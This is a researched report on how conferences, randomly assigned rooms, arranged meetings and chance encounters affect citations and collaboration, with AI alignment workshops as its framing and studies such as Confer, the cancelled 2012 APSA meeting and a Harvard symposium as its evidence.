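# Scheduled meetings and chance encounters in the spread of AI alignment ideas

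## What counts as a scheduled meeting or a chance encounter

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable. Researchers exchange ideas in papers and forum posts, and in person at workshops, in shared offices and over meals. The organisers who pay for these gatherings have to decide how much time to fill with booked meetings and how much to leave open. Most of the careful evidence on that choice comes from outside alignment, from computer science conferences, a medical school and ordinary workplaces.

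### Alignment research in outline

The peer-reviewed Alignment Journal invites work on "understanding, predicting and steering AI systems", which is about as broad as definitions of AI alignment get. Many people call the same work "AI safety", though that term is broader. The field is young, and *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), which catalogues its events by year, lists almost none before 2012 and places the first technical research directions between 2015 and 2017.

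Several groups work on alignment, and their methods differ a good deal. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Agent foundations researchers use mathematics and philosophy to seek exact definitions of notions such as agency and abstraction. *Expert Survey* (2025), a questionnaire on research priorities, includes one of their open problems, which is that no clear boundary separates an agent from its environment. Oversight researchers ask how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists two of their approaches. In one, AI systems debate each other, because true claims should be easier to defend than false ones. In the other, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Evaluation researchers build tests for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception.

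Governance covers policy, institutions and advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 49 organisations and the equivalent of 500 full-time staff on this non-technical side. AI ethics has separate roots in the social study of technology and applied ethics. It concentrates on harms that existing systems cause, such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

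### Three kinds of contact

A scheduled meeting is a conversation or talk that the participant chose in advance, for example by booking it or marking it in the programme. On 2 and 3 March 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI held a workshop in London on the risks of artificial general intelligence, the latest in a series listed on its page, *London Alignment Workshop* (2026). Attendees could use an app, Swapcard, to see who was coming and book one-on-one conversations. A newcomer to the field, who described the workshop in *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), booked three or four a day.

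In an arranged encounter, an organiser brings together people who have not chosen each other, by assigning them a room, a group or a seat. The notice for the *Berkeley alignment collaborator speed meeting* of January 2023 described a format borrowed from speed dating: two hours of short one-on-one conversations, with a change of partner at regular intervals, then an hour of free socialising. Everyone who came wanted a collaborator, but they did not choose whom they were paired with. Organisers can also match people according to who they think will suit each other, rather than simply rotating partners. For BlueDot Impact's *Networking for impact in AI Safety*, an online event with eight-minute conversations, staff promised to match people by the interests and complementary skills on their registration forms.

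A chance encounter is contact that neither the participants nor an organiser planned. The London newcomer, who was working on ways to test whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge or just no longer outputs it, had one during a coffee break. A researcher there shared a paper she was writing and suggested that they might collaborate later, which was still only a possibility when the account appeared. Such contact depends heavily on sharing a space. Fraser and Mancl (2023) observe in *Report on the Future of Conferences* that remote attendees miss the side conversations.

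Some conversations are hard to classify as scheduled or chance. In separate one-on-ones in London, two people told the newcomer to speak to the same man because his work overlapped with the newcomer's. That conversation was one of the most useful of the workshop. The newcomer sought it out, but would not have known to do so without the earlier meetings.

A scheduled event can still surprise some of the people who attend it, so dividing contact into scheduled and unscheduled is not enough. For example, someone goes to a conference session for one talk, stays for the next three because walking out would be rude, and hears an idea they would never have looked up. Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, found that computer scientists picked up a substantial part of what they learned from conference talks in this way. An organiser who counts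 that learning as scheduled will credit people's ability to pick the right talks, while one who counts it as chance may cut sessions to make room for coffee breaks and lose the learning. An unsought talk is closest to an arranged encounter, since the programme committee put it next to the talk the listener came for.

Researchers add to the confusion by using the word "serendipity" for quite different events. Teplitskiy and colleagues mean a talk the listener had not sought out. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, mean an encounter they set up by assigning scientists to rooms at random. They open with a case that fits neither use neatly. In 2013 the cell biologist William Earnshaw happened to hear a talk by Job Dekker and Leonid Mirny on the structure of chromosomes, realised that his laboratory's methods could improve their computer models, and went up to them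 afterwards. The three laboratories published together in *Science* in 2018. Only Earnshaw's presence in the audience was accidental, since the talk was on a programme and he chose to approach the speakers.

### What can come of a meeting

Idea diffusion is the uptake of an idea by someone who did not originate it. Researchers usually measure it by citations, which are easy to count but only loosely tied to influence, since people cite work that did not affect them and absorb work they never cite. A new collaboration is easier to recognise, because two people who had not worked together before apply for a grant or publish a paper together. Recombination means making a new idea by joining existing ideas for the first time, and it is the hardest of these outcomes to observe. Lane and colleagues approximate it by counting subject keywords that appeared in the publications of only one of two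 scientists before an event and in the other's afterwards. This count can show that a topic passed from one scientist to the other, but not whether the second scientist combined it with anything new.

A format can help one outcome and do nothing for another, because different outcomes require different things. A citation takes only a line in a bibliography, so a fifteen-minute talk may be enough to produce one. A joint paper takes months of work, compatible calendars and some trust, and two people can't judge any of these by sitting next to each other in a lecture hall. For recombination, people need to know different things but share enough background to follow each other, so the closest colleagues and complete strangers are both poor candidates.

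The outcomes can even move in opposite directions. Lane and colleagues found that face-to-face conversation among the medical researchers they followed reduced later citations between people from the same clinical field. They attribute this to rivalry, since scientists who discover how close their projects are have reason to set themselves apart. Yet pairs whose fields partly overlapped gained more joint papers from talking than same-field pairs did.

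### Search cost, homophily and semantic distance

Search cost is the time and effort needed to find a relevant person or idea and judge whether it is useful. For collaborators, the judging takes most of the effort. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, lists what a scientist would want to know about a possible partner: whether their skills complement each other, what the partner's current interests are, what funding and equipment the partner has access to, whether the partner has time, and whether the two would get on. A publication list contains little of this information. The two people in London who independently named the same man reduced the newcomer's search cost.

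High search costs are one possible reason for homophily, the tendency of people to associate with those like themselves. In a co-authorship network, where a link joins two people who have written a paper together, homophily has a simple measure:

homophily = links within the same group ÷ all links

Roytburg and Miller put the figure at 83.1% for researchers in AI safety and AI ethics. This share needs a baseline, because two groups of equal size that linked up at random would score about 50%. Roytburg and Miller therefore shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels across the same network many times, and the real figure was well above the shuffled results.

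The cause of homophily matters to anyone planning an event. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that people may work with others like themselves partly because people unlike them are hard to find and assess. If so, bringing strangers together should help. It will help less if people prefer to work with people like themselves, or disagree with the other side about what is worth doing. Some disagreement of this kind exists over AI safety, whose critics argue that attention to remote catastrophes draws money and talent away from people whom AI systems are harming today.

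Semantic distance is a numerical measure of how different two bodies of text are, and so of how far apart two research topics lie. Teplitskiy and colleagues use software that turns each paper's title and abstract into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that papers on similar subjects get similar vectors. The distance between papers *a* and *b* is then

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

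where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of the vector. The result is 0 when both vectors point the same way and rises as they diverge. To place a talk relative to a person, Teplitskiy and colleagues average its distance from everything that person published in the previous five years. An attendee with three earlier papers, at distances of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.21 from a talk, would be 0.16 away from it. That is almost exactly the average for talks that attendees in the study had marked as interesting, and even the most remote of those talks was only about 0.31 away. The numbers are useful for ranking talks as nearer or farther and mean little by themselves.

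Lane and colleagues use a cruder measure, the number of subject keywords two scientists already share. They count up to two as low similarity, three to eleven as moderate, and more than eleven as high. Both measures depend on vocabulary. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers who study "transparency" and safety researchers who study "interpretability" are both dealing with models that nobody can see into, so the measures might overstate the distance between two such people.

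### Why people who met are a poor comparison

Comparing people who met with people who did not proves little about whether meetings matter, because people choose whom they meet. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021), a study of scientific conferences, found that pairs who went on to collaborate had interacted more at the event than pairs who did not. The interaction may have led to the collaboration, or the two may have already had a project in mind and sought each other out, so the researchers went on to compare one conference's real timetable with alternatives. The same selection problem affects talks, since people attend the ones closest to their work and might well have cited those papers anyway. Asking attendees what they learned does not solve the problem, because they cannot know what they would have learned without going.

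Random assignment removes the problem. Boudreau and colleagues persuaded Harvard Medical School to require that applicants for a research grant attend an evening symposium, and they assigned about 400 participants to breakout rooms at random. Pairs who shared a room should therefore have been similar, on average, to pairs who did not in everything that came before: common interests, old friendships, ambition. Any later difference between them must come from sharing a room or from chance, and standard statistical tests can estimate how large a difference chance could produce. Lane and colleagues, who followed the same participants for six years, also found that the two sets of pairs had published together and cited each other at similar rates before the symposium.

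Without random assignment, researchers can sometimes use an outside accident. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe a study by de Leon and McQuillin, who used the sudden cancellation of a large political science conference to compare the fate of its papers with that of papers from other years and from a smaller conference that went ahead. The presenters had not chosen to stay away, so the selection problem largely disappears. But a cancellation removes the talks, banquets and corridor conversations together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Teplitskiy and colleagues use a smaller accident, the scheduling conflict, in which two people want to hear the same talk but one of them is also interested in another talk at the same hour. Their method assumes that these conflicts are more or less random after adjusting for differences between people and between papers. An attendee who rearranges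 a whole day around one talk would violate that assumption, so they run separate checks for it.

Even a perfect lottery leaves one difficulty. An organiser can put two people in a room but cannot make them talk. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being given an opportunity, whether or not the person took it. Suppose an organiser assigns 1,000 pairs of researchers to the same room and 1,000 to different rooms, and that only pairs in the same room ever talk. These are invented figures:

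| Pairs | Number | Later write a paper together | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same room, talked | 300 | 14 | 4.7% |
| Same room, did not talk | 700 | 6 | 0.9% |
| Same room, all | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Different rooms | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |

The intention-to-treat effect is 2.0% minus 1.4%, or 0.6 percentage points. Comparing the same-room pairs who talked with those who didn't would give 3.8 points, but that reintroduces the selection problem, because the pairs who talked were already more likely to collaborate. A sounder estimate of the effect of talking uses the six extra papers in the same-room group. If sharing a room leads to extra papers only through conversation, all six came from the 300 pairs who talked, so the effect of talking is 6 ÷ 300, or 2 percentage points.

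The effect of sharing a room is smaller than the effect of talking, but it is often more useful to event organisers because they control the rooms. Teplitskiy and colleagues could estimate only the effect of being able to attend a talk, because their data don't show which talks people attended. The effect of sitting through a talk is therefore probably larger than their results. Lane and colleagues could estimate the effects of both sharing a room and talking, because their participants wore electronic badges that recorded who stood face to face for at least a minute. Their estimates for talking are about eight times those for sharing a room, which implies that sharing a room raised the proportion of pairs who talked by only about 13 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the room mattered only through conversations the badges recorded, which would be false if, for example, researchers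 learned from each other's posters without speaking.

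## Conference talks people chose and talks they happened to hear

Researchers can read most computer science papers online, so a conference talk has to add something to the paper to be worth the trip. To measure what talks add, Teplitskiy and colleagues analyzed records from Confer, a scheduling application that attendees used at 25 in-person computer science conferences between 2013 and 2020.

Attendees browsed the programme in Confer, pressed "Like" on the papers that interested them and received a personal timetable of the talks. The records cover 5,996 papers and 2,481 users, who pressed "Like" 83,726 times, about 34 times each. Teplitskiy and colleagues took a Like as a sign that the user meant to hear the talk. They then searched each user's later publications for citations of the papers presented.

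### How a timetable clash stands in for an experiment

Within two years, users cited 3.5% of the papers they had liked and 0.8% of the other papers in the same sessions. Users may have liked papers they would have cited anyway, which could explain the gap, so Teplitskiy and colleagues compare liked papers only with other liked papers. An attendee who likes two talks that start at the same time can hear only one, so on average she has a one-in-two chance of hearing each. With three talks at once, the chance is one in three. If hearing a talk makes a citation more likely, she should be less likely to cite papers whose talks clashed than papers whose talks she was free to hear.

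In words, the chance that a user cites a paper equals a baseline plus the presentation effect divided by the number of clashes plus one. In symbols, for user *j* and paper *i*:

Pr(*j* cites *i*) = aᵢ + uⱼ + τ / (cᵢⱼ + 1)

Here cᵢⱼ is the number of other liked talks in the same slot, and τ is the presentation effect. The fixed effects aᵢ and uⱼ give each paper and each user a separate constant. A paper's constant absorbs whatever makes it more or less citable for everybody, such as a famous author or a good place in the programme. A user's constant absorbs how much that person publishes, cites and goes to talks. The estimate of τ then comes from comparing users who had a clash for a paper with users who did not have one for the same paper, after allowing for each user's general habits. The average of the constants is the baseline chance of a citation when the user has no opportunity to hear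 the talk.

For liked papers, the baseline chance of a citation after two years is 2.4% and τ is 1.5 percentage points. A user with no clash therefore cites a liked paper with a probability of 2.4 + 1.5 = 3.9%. One clash halves the opportunity, which lowers the probability to 2.4 + 0.75 = 3.15%, and two clashes lower it to 2.9%. A full opportunity raises the chance of a citation by 62.5% compared with no opportunity.

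Even at baseline, the user had already picked the paper out of the programme and could read it online for free at any time. So the 1.5 points measure what the opportunity to hear a talk of about fifteen minutes adds.

Confer's records did not include each talk's exact time, so Teplitskiy and colleagues inferred it from the session's start time and the order of the talks. Wrong guesses would count some clashing talks as non-clashing and vice versa, which would normally make the effect look smaller than it is.

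### What the talks added

One year after a conference, the presentation effect for liked papers was 1.3 percentage points on a baseline of 1.2%, so being able to hear the talk roughly doubled the chance of a citation. After five years, the effect was 2.4 points on a baseline of 3.7%. It grew for five years and then levelled off, whereas it should have shrunk if talks had only led people to cite papers sooner than they otherwise would have. The estimates for eight and nine years are less reliable because only the oldest conferences could be followed for that long.

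The same method works for unmarked talks in the same session as a liked one, which account for 108,402 pairs of user and paper in the records. Teplitskiy and colleagues assign each unmarked talk the average number of clashes among the talks the user liked in that session. If a user liked two talks out of four, one with a single clash and one with three, the other two talks each get a clash level of (1 + 3) / 2 = 2.

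Users had a 0.4% chance of citing an unmarked paper if they had no opportunity to hear it presented, and a full opportunity added 0.5 percentage points. This gain is a third of the gain for liked papers, but it more than doubles the baseline. A likely reason is that a talk can show listeners that an unmarked paper is relevant, and can also hold their attention long enough for the details to sink in, as it does for liked papers.

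To find out how much of the total came from unmarked talks, Teplitskiy and colleagues add up τ / (c + 1) over every pair of user and paper. The sum for liked papers is 934.9 extra citations, counting each user's citing of a paper once. The sum for unmarked papers is 410.3. The unmarked share is

410.3 / (934.9 + 410.3) = 410.3 / 1,345.2 = 30.5%

Teplitskiy and colleagues call this the serendipitous share. It is as large as it is partly because unmarked pairs outnumbered liked ones.

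These numbers are small in absolute terms. The 1,345 extra citations amount to about one for every two users, and a user with no clashes still left 96 out of 100 liked papers uncited after two years. Anyone deciding whether to fly to a conference would also want to know what else they'd get from the talks, which citations mostly don't measure.

The 30.5% share is also imprecise, and a range of a fifth to two fifths is safer. The effect for unmarked papers has a standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, of about 0.1 points. Moving that effect by two standard errors either way, while keeping the effect for liked papers fixed, gives a share between 21% and 38%. *Does anyone learn anything new at conferences?* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2023), which summarised an earlier version of the analysis, put the share at about 22% and the boost from presentations at about 50%.

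It is debatable whether all of this learning was serendipitous. Confer did not record whether a user had seen an unmarked paper or had never scrolled that far. Some users may also have liked one talk to bookmark a whole session they planned to sit through. The low baseline of 0.4% is good evidence that users would rarely have cited these papers without the talk, but weaker evidence that they heard the talk by accident.

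### Near and distant subjects

Teplitskiy and colleagues tested whether unsought talks are useful mainly for bringing in ideas far from the user's own work. They sorted talks into four equal groups by their semantic distance from the user's earlier papers. The table gives the presentation effect for each group, in percentage points after two years. The last column comes from a separate calculation that adjusts for how distant the user's liked talks in that session were.

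| Distance from the user's work | Liked talks | Unmarked talks | Unmarked talks, allowing for distance of liked talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest quarter | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Second quarter | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Third quarter | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Farthest quarter | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Nearly all of the learning from unmarked talks came from the quarter closest to the user's own work, and the most distant unmarked talks had an effect of about zero. Listeners may find distant ideas hard to use, or they may never have heard them, because users who had liked only distant talks in a session may have skipped it. The last column compares sessions whose liked talks were equally close to the user's work, so attendance should have been about the same. The distant unmarked talks still produced far fewer citations, which favours the first explanation. However, this comparison leaves out the fixed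 effects for users and papers, so differences between people could bias it more than the main results.

The pattern suggests that the effort of searching matters, even for papers close to someone's own work, which should be easy to find and absorb. These attendees could browse the whole programme and mark the talks they wanted, yet they missed papers that they went on to cite after hearing fifteen-minute talks about them. The talks they hadn't chosen mostly made up for what their searches had missed within their own subject.

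Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that events intended to bring distant fields together will probably have very limited success. Their results support this for short talks and citations within two years. The researchers have no evidence about longer contact, such as a week of conversation, in which a listener can ask what unfamiliar terms mean.

### Testing the Confer results

If attendees arranged their timetables to avoid clashes with their favourite talks, the presentation effect would look larger than it was. Teplitskiy and colleagues ran two checks. The first added two predictors of interest to the model: semantic distance, and whether the user and an author worked at the same institution. Both strongly predicted citations, and sharing an institution raised the chance of citing a liked paper by 4 points. If clashes had depended on interest, adding these predictors should have changed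 the presentation effects, but they stayed at 1.5 and 0.5 points.

For the second check, Teplitskiy and colleagues dropped every pair with no clash, about half of the data, because a tidied timetable would have no clashes left around a favourite talk. If tidying had produced the effects, they should have shrunk, but they rose to 4.3 points for liked papers and 1.8 for unmarked ones. This makes tidying an unlikely explanation, though a near tripling is an awkward result for a robustness check. They suggest that the effects may have grown because younger researchers like more papers, and so have more clashes, and also learn more from talks. The formula may also be at fault, because it counts somebody with a free slot and one liked talk as having a full opportunity to hear it, when that person may well be at lunch. Either way, the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

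Teplitskiy and colleagues also fitted logistic models, which suit yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a user cited a paper. The effects were again positive. But with fixed effects, these models have to drop users and papers whose outcomes never vary. That left only about a quarter of the liked pairs and a fifteenth of the unmarked ones, so the models are little help in estimating the size of the effect.

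Citations are an imperfect record of learning, as in other studies that use them, and this study also has some errors in linking people to their publications. One of the researchers checked twenty users by hand and found that 90% were matched correctly. Matching errors are more likely to hide an effect than to create one.

Most of the data came from two annual conferences on how people use computers, CHI (human factors in computing) and CSCW (computer-supported cooperative work). The results therefore mostly describe one research community, although the other conferences covered subjects such as databases and data mining. All of the conferences presented finished papers, so the talks could not have raised citations by helping authors improve their drafts.

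For anyone planning an event, the study's most important limit is that it counts only one kind of serendipity. Teplitskiy and colleagues did not track citations from social or non-research sessions, including 56 coffee breaks, 41 lunches and 28 receptions, where most chance encounters happen. The 30.5% therefore excludes corridor conversations. Teplitskiy and colleagues expect that including them would increase serendipity's contribution. It would add unplanned citations, but its effect on the share is less certain, because people also use coffee breaks for prearranged meetings.

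The paper was last revised in January 2024, and Teplitskiy and colleagues list only the preprint on their research group's page at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis at conferences in another field.

### The meeting that Hurricane Isaac cancelled

Researchers cannot use timetable clashes to measure the effect of the conference around a talk. The best evidence on that effect comes from the cancelled 2012 annual meeting of the American Political Science Association (APSA), which was due to open in New Orleans on 30 August. Around 3,000 people give presentations at the meeting in a normal year. The association cancelled it with less than 48 hours' notice because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already public, so researchers could see who would have presented what, and in which session.

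De Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, followed the papers on that programme. Comparing them with papers from earlier APSA meetings would not have been enough, because older papers have had more time to collect citations. They needed a second conference to show how papers from 2012 would have done anyway, and chose the annual meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association (MPSA). It has a very similar format and takes place in April, so the hurricane could not have affected who attended in 2012. Economists call the resulting calculation difference-in-differences:

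effect of the cancellation = (APSA 2012 − APSA 2009–11) − (MPSA 2012 − MPSA 2009–11)

The first bracket is the change at the cancelled conference, and the second is the change that would presumably have happened without a hurricane. The method assumes that the two conferences would otherwise have changed in parallel. A petition by 1,109 academics to boycott the 2012 meeting over Louisiana's refusal to recognise same-sex marriages could have undermined that assumption. Only 30 of them registered for New Orleans. De Leon and McQuillin found no sign that the petitioners went to the MPSA meeting instead, or that their publication records differed from those of other participants.

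Four years later, the cancellation had reduced a paper's chance of having at least one citation by 5.7 percentage points. By then, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited, so holding the meeting would have raised that figure by nearly 40%. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 points. The loss was larger, at 9.1 points, when de Leon and McQuillin compared papers by the same author across different meetings. It was 4.7 points, which chance alone could explain, when they kept only APSA and MPSA papers whose authors had similar records.

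These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.5 points from Confer. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated whether a given attendee would cite a given paper, while de Leon and McQuillin recorded whether anyone at all cited a paper. The political scientists were also presenting drafts, usually in sessions with a discussant appointed to comment on them. A conference can therefore help a paper through what de Leon and McQuillin call advertisement, where more people hear of the paper, and maturation, where the author improves it or gets it into a form fit to circulate.

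In the comparison within authors, the chance of a citation from another participant fell by 45% of its average, and the chance of one from an outsider fell by 43%. If advertisement were the main cause, citations should have fallen more among participants, who would have heard the talk. The similar declines fit maturation better, as does the finding that papers from the cancelled meeting were less likely to be online in any version two years later.

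The pattern was different for papers whose authors had more than two earlier publications. Their clearest loss was in citations from people in the same session (the chair, the discussant and the other presenters), which became 6 points less likely. These people would have sat through the talk because the organisers had put them on the same panel, much as Confer's users sat through talks they had not marked. But De Leon and McQuillin split their data in many ways, and with so many comparisons some differences will look convincing by chance.

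Citations can also rise between people who meet without presenting anything to each other. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* reports that serving together on panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health increased citations between scientists for up to ten years. The increase was greater for pairs who had met more often. One meeting is enough to learn that a colleague's work exists, so the greater increase after repeated meetings suggests that familiarity matters as well as awareness.

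### Co-authors who never met in New Orleans

The same cancellation provides evidence on collaboration, which Confer's records do not cover. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin traced 17,467 political scientists across the APSA and MPSA meetings of 2009 to 2012. For each meeting, they counted how many participants later wrote a working paper or article with another participant. They excluded pairs who were presenting a paper together at the meeting, and papers that appeared so soon afterwards that the work must have already begun.

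On average, 15.6% of participants went on to write with another participant. The cancellation reduced this share by 2.4 points, or about 16%. The loss was mainly in collaborations between people at different institutions, as one would expect, since colleagues in the same department can talk without attending the New Orleans meeting. A simple comparison of the averages implies that only 76 pairs who would have worked together did not, out of nearly nine million possible pairs on the programme.

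An organiser would want to know where those pairs would have met. APSA divides its programme into themes, such as political psychology or international security, and each theme contains many sessions. This table gives the estimates, in percentage points, by how close two people were on the programme.

| New joint work with a participant in | Average share of participants | Effect of the cancellation | Standard error |
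|---|---|---|---|
| the same session | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| the same theme | 4.9 | −2.5 | 0.7 |
| a different theme | 12.8 | −1.2 | 0.9 |

The cancellation halved collaboration within themes and had no detectable effect on collaboration within sessions. People may find co-authors with similar interests in corridors and at receptions rather than by sitting on a panel together, but the result for sessions is too imprecise to establish this. Collaborations within a session were so rare that the data are also consistent with a fall of half. Campos and colleagues note that their finding contrasts with the Harvard experiment, in which sharing a room clearly increased collaboration. The effect within themes was also only half as large, and no longer distinguishable from chance, among people certain to have attended because they were a sole author, a chair or a discussant.

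Teplitskiy and colleagues see their results as some support for building conferences around talks instead of informal networking, and add that informal activities tend to include fewer people. However, their records include no measure of networking to compare with the talks. There is a good case for talks as a way to spread ideas, but evidence from political science weakly favours the rest of the conference for finding co-authors.

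The missing collaborations hardly changed the number of papers each person published, and there were some hints that people found other co-authors who had not been on the programme. But the matches may have been worse. Among pairs who did publish together, those from the cancelled meeting published in journals about five places lower in a ranking of 149, and were 9 percentage points less likely to reach the top quarter of journals.

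Campos and colleagues argue that conferences lead people out of their existing circles. They measure this with the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among a person's co-authors who have also written with each other. Someone with four co-authors has six pairs of co-authors, so if two of those pairs have written together, the coefficient is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. A high value means a tight clique. The table shows how much the coefficient changed for each group of participants once they added the papers from a two-year window after the meeting.

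| Meeting | APSA | MPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −0.047 | −0.025 |
| 2010 | −0.040 | −0.022 |
| 2011 | −0.039 | −0.043 |
| 2012 | −0.030 | −0.031 |

Clustering fell every time, as people gained co-authors from outside their cliques, but among the APSA groups it fell least after the cancelled meeting. The average APSA change for 2009 to 2011 was −0.042, and the 2012 change was 0.012 higher. The average MPSA change was −0.030, and the 2012 change was 0.002 lower. The difference-in-differences estimate of the cancellation's effect is therefore 0.012 − (−0.002) = 0.014, which means clusters were tighter than they would otherwise have been.

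One cancelled conference is weak evidence that conferences loosen clusters. The MPSA figure moved by 0.021 between 2010 and 2011 without any hurricane, which is more than the estimated effect. After controlling for individual differences, Campos and colleagues found a 10.7% probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the cancellation had made no difference. That probability fell to 4% when they left out people who had been on both programmes in the same year. The idea is plausible and fits the losses between institutions, but confirming it would take a second cancelled conference.

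The New Orleans results cover thousands of papers and people, but they all come from one cancelled meeting, so anything else unusual about APSA in 2012 would be mixed in with the effect of the hurricane. For example, the meeting also hosts job interviews, which were cancelled too. Campos and colleagues found that political science candidates got academic posts at the usual rate that year, so the job market is an unlikely explanation.

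### A week at a Gordon Research Conference

Small, specialised gatherings may work differently from a meeting of thousands. The Gordon Research Conferences bring 80 to 150 scientists to a remote site for a week, with one session at a time and informal activities in the afternoons. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied 1,254 people who attended fifteen of these conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995. They matched each attendee with one or two scientists who had similar research interests and publication records but had not attended.

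Attendees who had never written with anyone else at the conference formed 9.4% more collaborations with other attendees than the comparison group. The increase was 19.5% for those who already had a co-author there. Overall collaboration, including with people who did not attend, did not rise significantly. As in political science, the conference seems to have changed whom people worked with more than how much they collaborated.

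The design is weaker than the other two because scientists applied to attend and the organisers chose among them. Two scientists can have identical publication records even if only one is looking for a collaborator. Chai and Freeman wanted to compare attendees with people the organisers had accepted but who did not come, but could not get the data. Instead, they predicted attendance from distance to the venue, career stage, and similarity to the typical attendee, and used these predictions in place of actual attendance.

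This correction works only if the three predictors affect later collaboration solely through attendance. Chai and Freeman's own results make that doubtful. Among attendees, junior scientists were 64% more likely to form new collaborations, and those who lived farther away were less likely to. The correction also greatly changes the estimated increase for people with no earlier co-author at the conference, from 10.5 times to 9.4%.

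Chai and Freeman also interviewed 18 life scientists, who described kinds of contact that none of these statistics measure. A French researcher first heard about microRNAs, small molecules that help to control genes, at a train station on the way to a conference, long before anyone published on them. A British molecular biologist had a theory but no confidence in it until a visitor from Harvard gave a talk about "something utterly different", which made a few experiments seem worth doing. Confer's records would show the influence of a talk like that only if the biologist had gone on to cite the visitor's paper.

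## Researchers assigned at random to the same room

Chai and Freeman could only study people who had applied to a conference and won a place. At Harvard Medical School in early 2012, Boudreau and colleagues used a lottery to decide which researchers would spend an evening together. They based two studies on these evenings, one of the grant applications participants made a few weeks later and one of the papers they wrote over the next six years. The results seem to conflict on which people are worth putting together.

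### Ninety minutes among posters

The medical school and its 17 affiliated hospitals and institutes employ more than 11,000 faculty. The hospitals have separate owners, and the largest is about three miles from most of the others. In *The Challenge and the Opportunity of Designing & Executing Field Experiments*, Lakhani quotes a former executive dean for research on how little scientists there knew about who could complement their work.

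In November 2011 the school offered up to $800,000, mostly in pilot grants of $50,000, for new clinical uses of advanced imaging such as MRI and PET. Such projects require an understanding of both the scanners and the disease, and few researchers have both. Applicants first sent in a short description of a medical problem that imaging might help with. The organisers received 471 descriptions and invited 435 applicants to a symposium, which ran in the same form on three consecutive nights. In total, 402 people attended, including a few invited imaging experts.

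Each night began with a half-hour talk on the grants and the technology. People then went to one of four rooms of 28 to 43 participants. The organisers had already put up a poster for each person, which gave the research question, why it mattered and what the project needed to succeed, in at most 300 characters each. For 45 minutes half the room stood by their posters while the other half walked around. After a 15-minute break they swapped.

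Everyone later received a booklet with the posters and contact details of participants from all three nights. People in different rooms therefore had the same written information about each other, but they had missed the chance to talk beside the posters. Proposals were due on 8 March, about five weeks after the symposium. Each needed at least two applicants, but only one had to have attended. The organisers told participants that reviewers would not see who was on a team, so nobody had a reason to favour people from their own room.

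### Eight extra pairs

Boudreau and colleagues compared pairs of people who had attended on the same night. Of the 19,962 pairs in different rooms, 33 applied for a grant together, or about 0.16%. Of the 6,702 pairs in the same room, 19 did, or 0.28%, which is about 75% higher. At the rate for different rooms, 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together, so the whole effect comes from about eight pairs. Lakhani, who helped to run the experiment, also warns about this in his slides.

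The estimate is imprecise. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112% for the rise, and even that looks too narrow. Their main estimate is 0.12 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.07. Two standard errors either way gives a range from just below zero to 0.26 points, or roughly −10% to 160%. A cruder check leads to a similar conclusion. About a quarter of pairs shared a room, so if rooms made no difference, about 13 of the 52 pairs who applied together would be expected to have shared one. The actual number was 19, and chance would produce a gap that large a little less than one time in ten.

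For an organiser, the number of extra applications matters more than the percentage. A room of 30 people contains

30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 pairs

and the session yields

435 × (0.28% − 0.16%) ≈ 0.5 extra joint applications.

Given the uncertainty in the estimate, a room could produce anywhere from no extra applications to about one. Thirty people spending 90 minutes each makes 45 hours, so at the central estimate one extra application takes nearly 90 hours of researchers' time. Boudreau and colleagues don't say whether that time was well spent. Reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs about the same as those from other pairs. The calculation doesn't apply to much larger rooms, because nobody can talk to a hundred people in 90 minutes, and small assigned groups at other scientific conferences have had a larger effect per pair.

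Still, any visible effect from one evening is surprising, since these people worked for the same university system and could look each other up in an online directory. The estimated effect is about a third of the difference associated with working in the same hospital. Having written a paper together before was about a hundred times stronger as a predictor.

An economist who discussed an earlier draft on a World Bank blog questioned the comparison because whether two people in a room team up may depend on who else is there, since one of them may prefer a third person's project. If a researcher who would have applied with somebody from the next room applies with somebody from her own room instead, the same-room count rises by one and the different-room count falls by one, but the number of collaborations stays the same. Boudreau and colleagues expect such competition for partners to have mattered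 very little, because joint applications were rare and people could join as many as they liked. But every application needed a partner, and 66% of them included only one person from the symposium. The evening may therefore have changed whom people applied with without changing how many applications they made, much as the conferences in political science and biology seem to have done.

### How much was left to chance

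Lane and colleagues call these meetings "engineered serendipity", but this report counts them as arranged encounters because the organisers made attendance compulsory, wrote the timetable and printed the posters. Only the choice of who shared a room was random. A 2019 draft by Lane and colleagues opens with a chance encounter for contrast. Robert Havekes and Peter Meerlo, two young neuroscientists, met at their department's coffee machine in 2005 and went on to publish 15 papers together.

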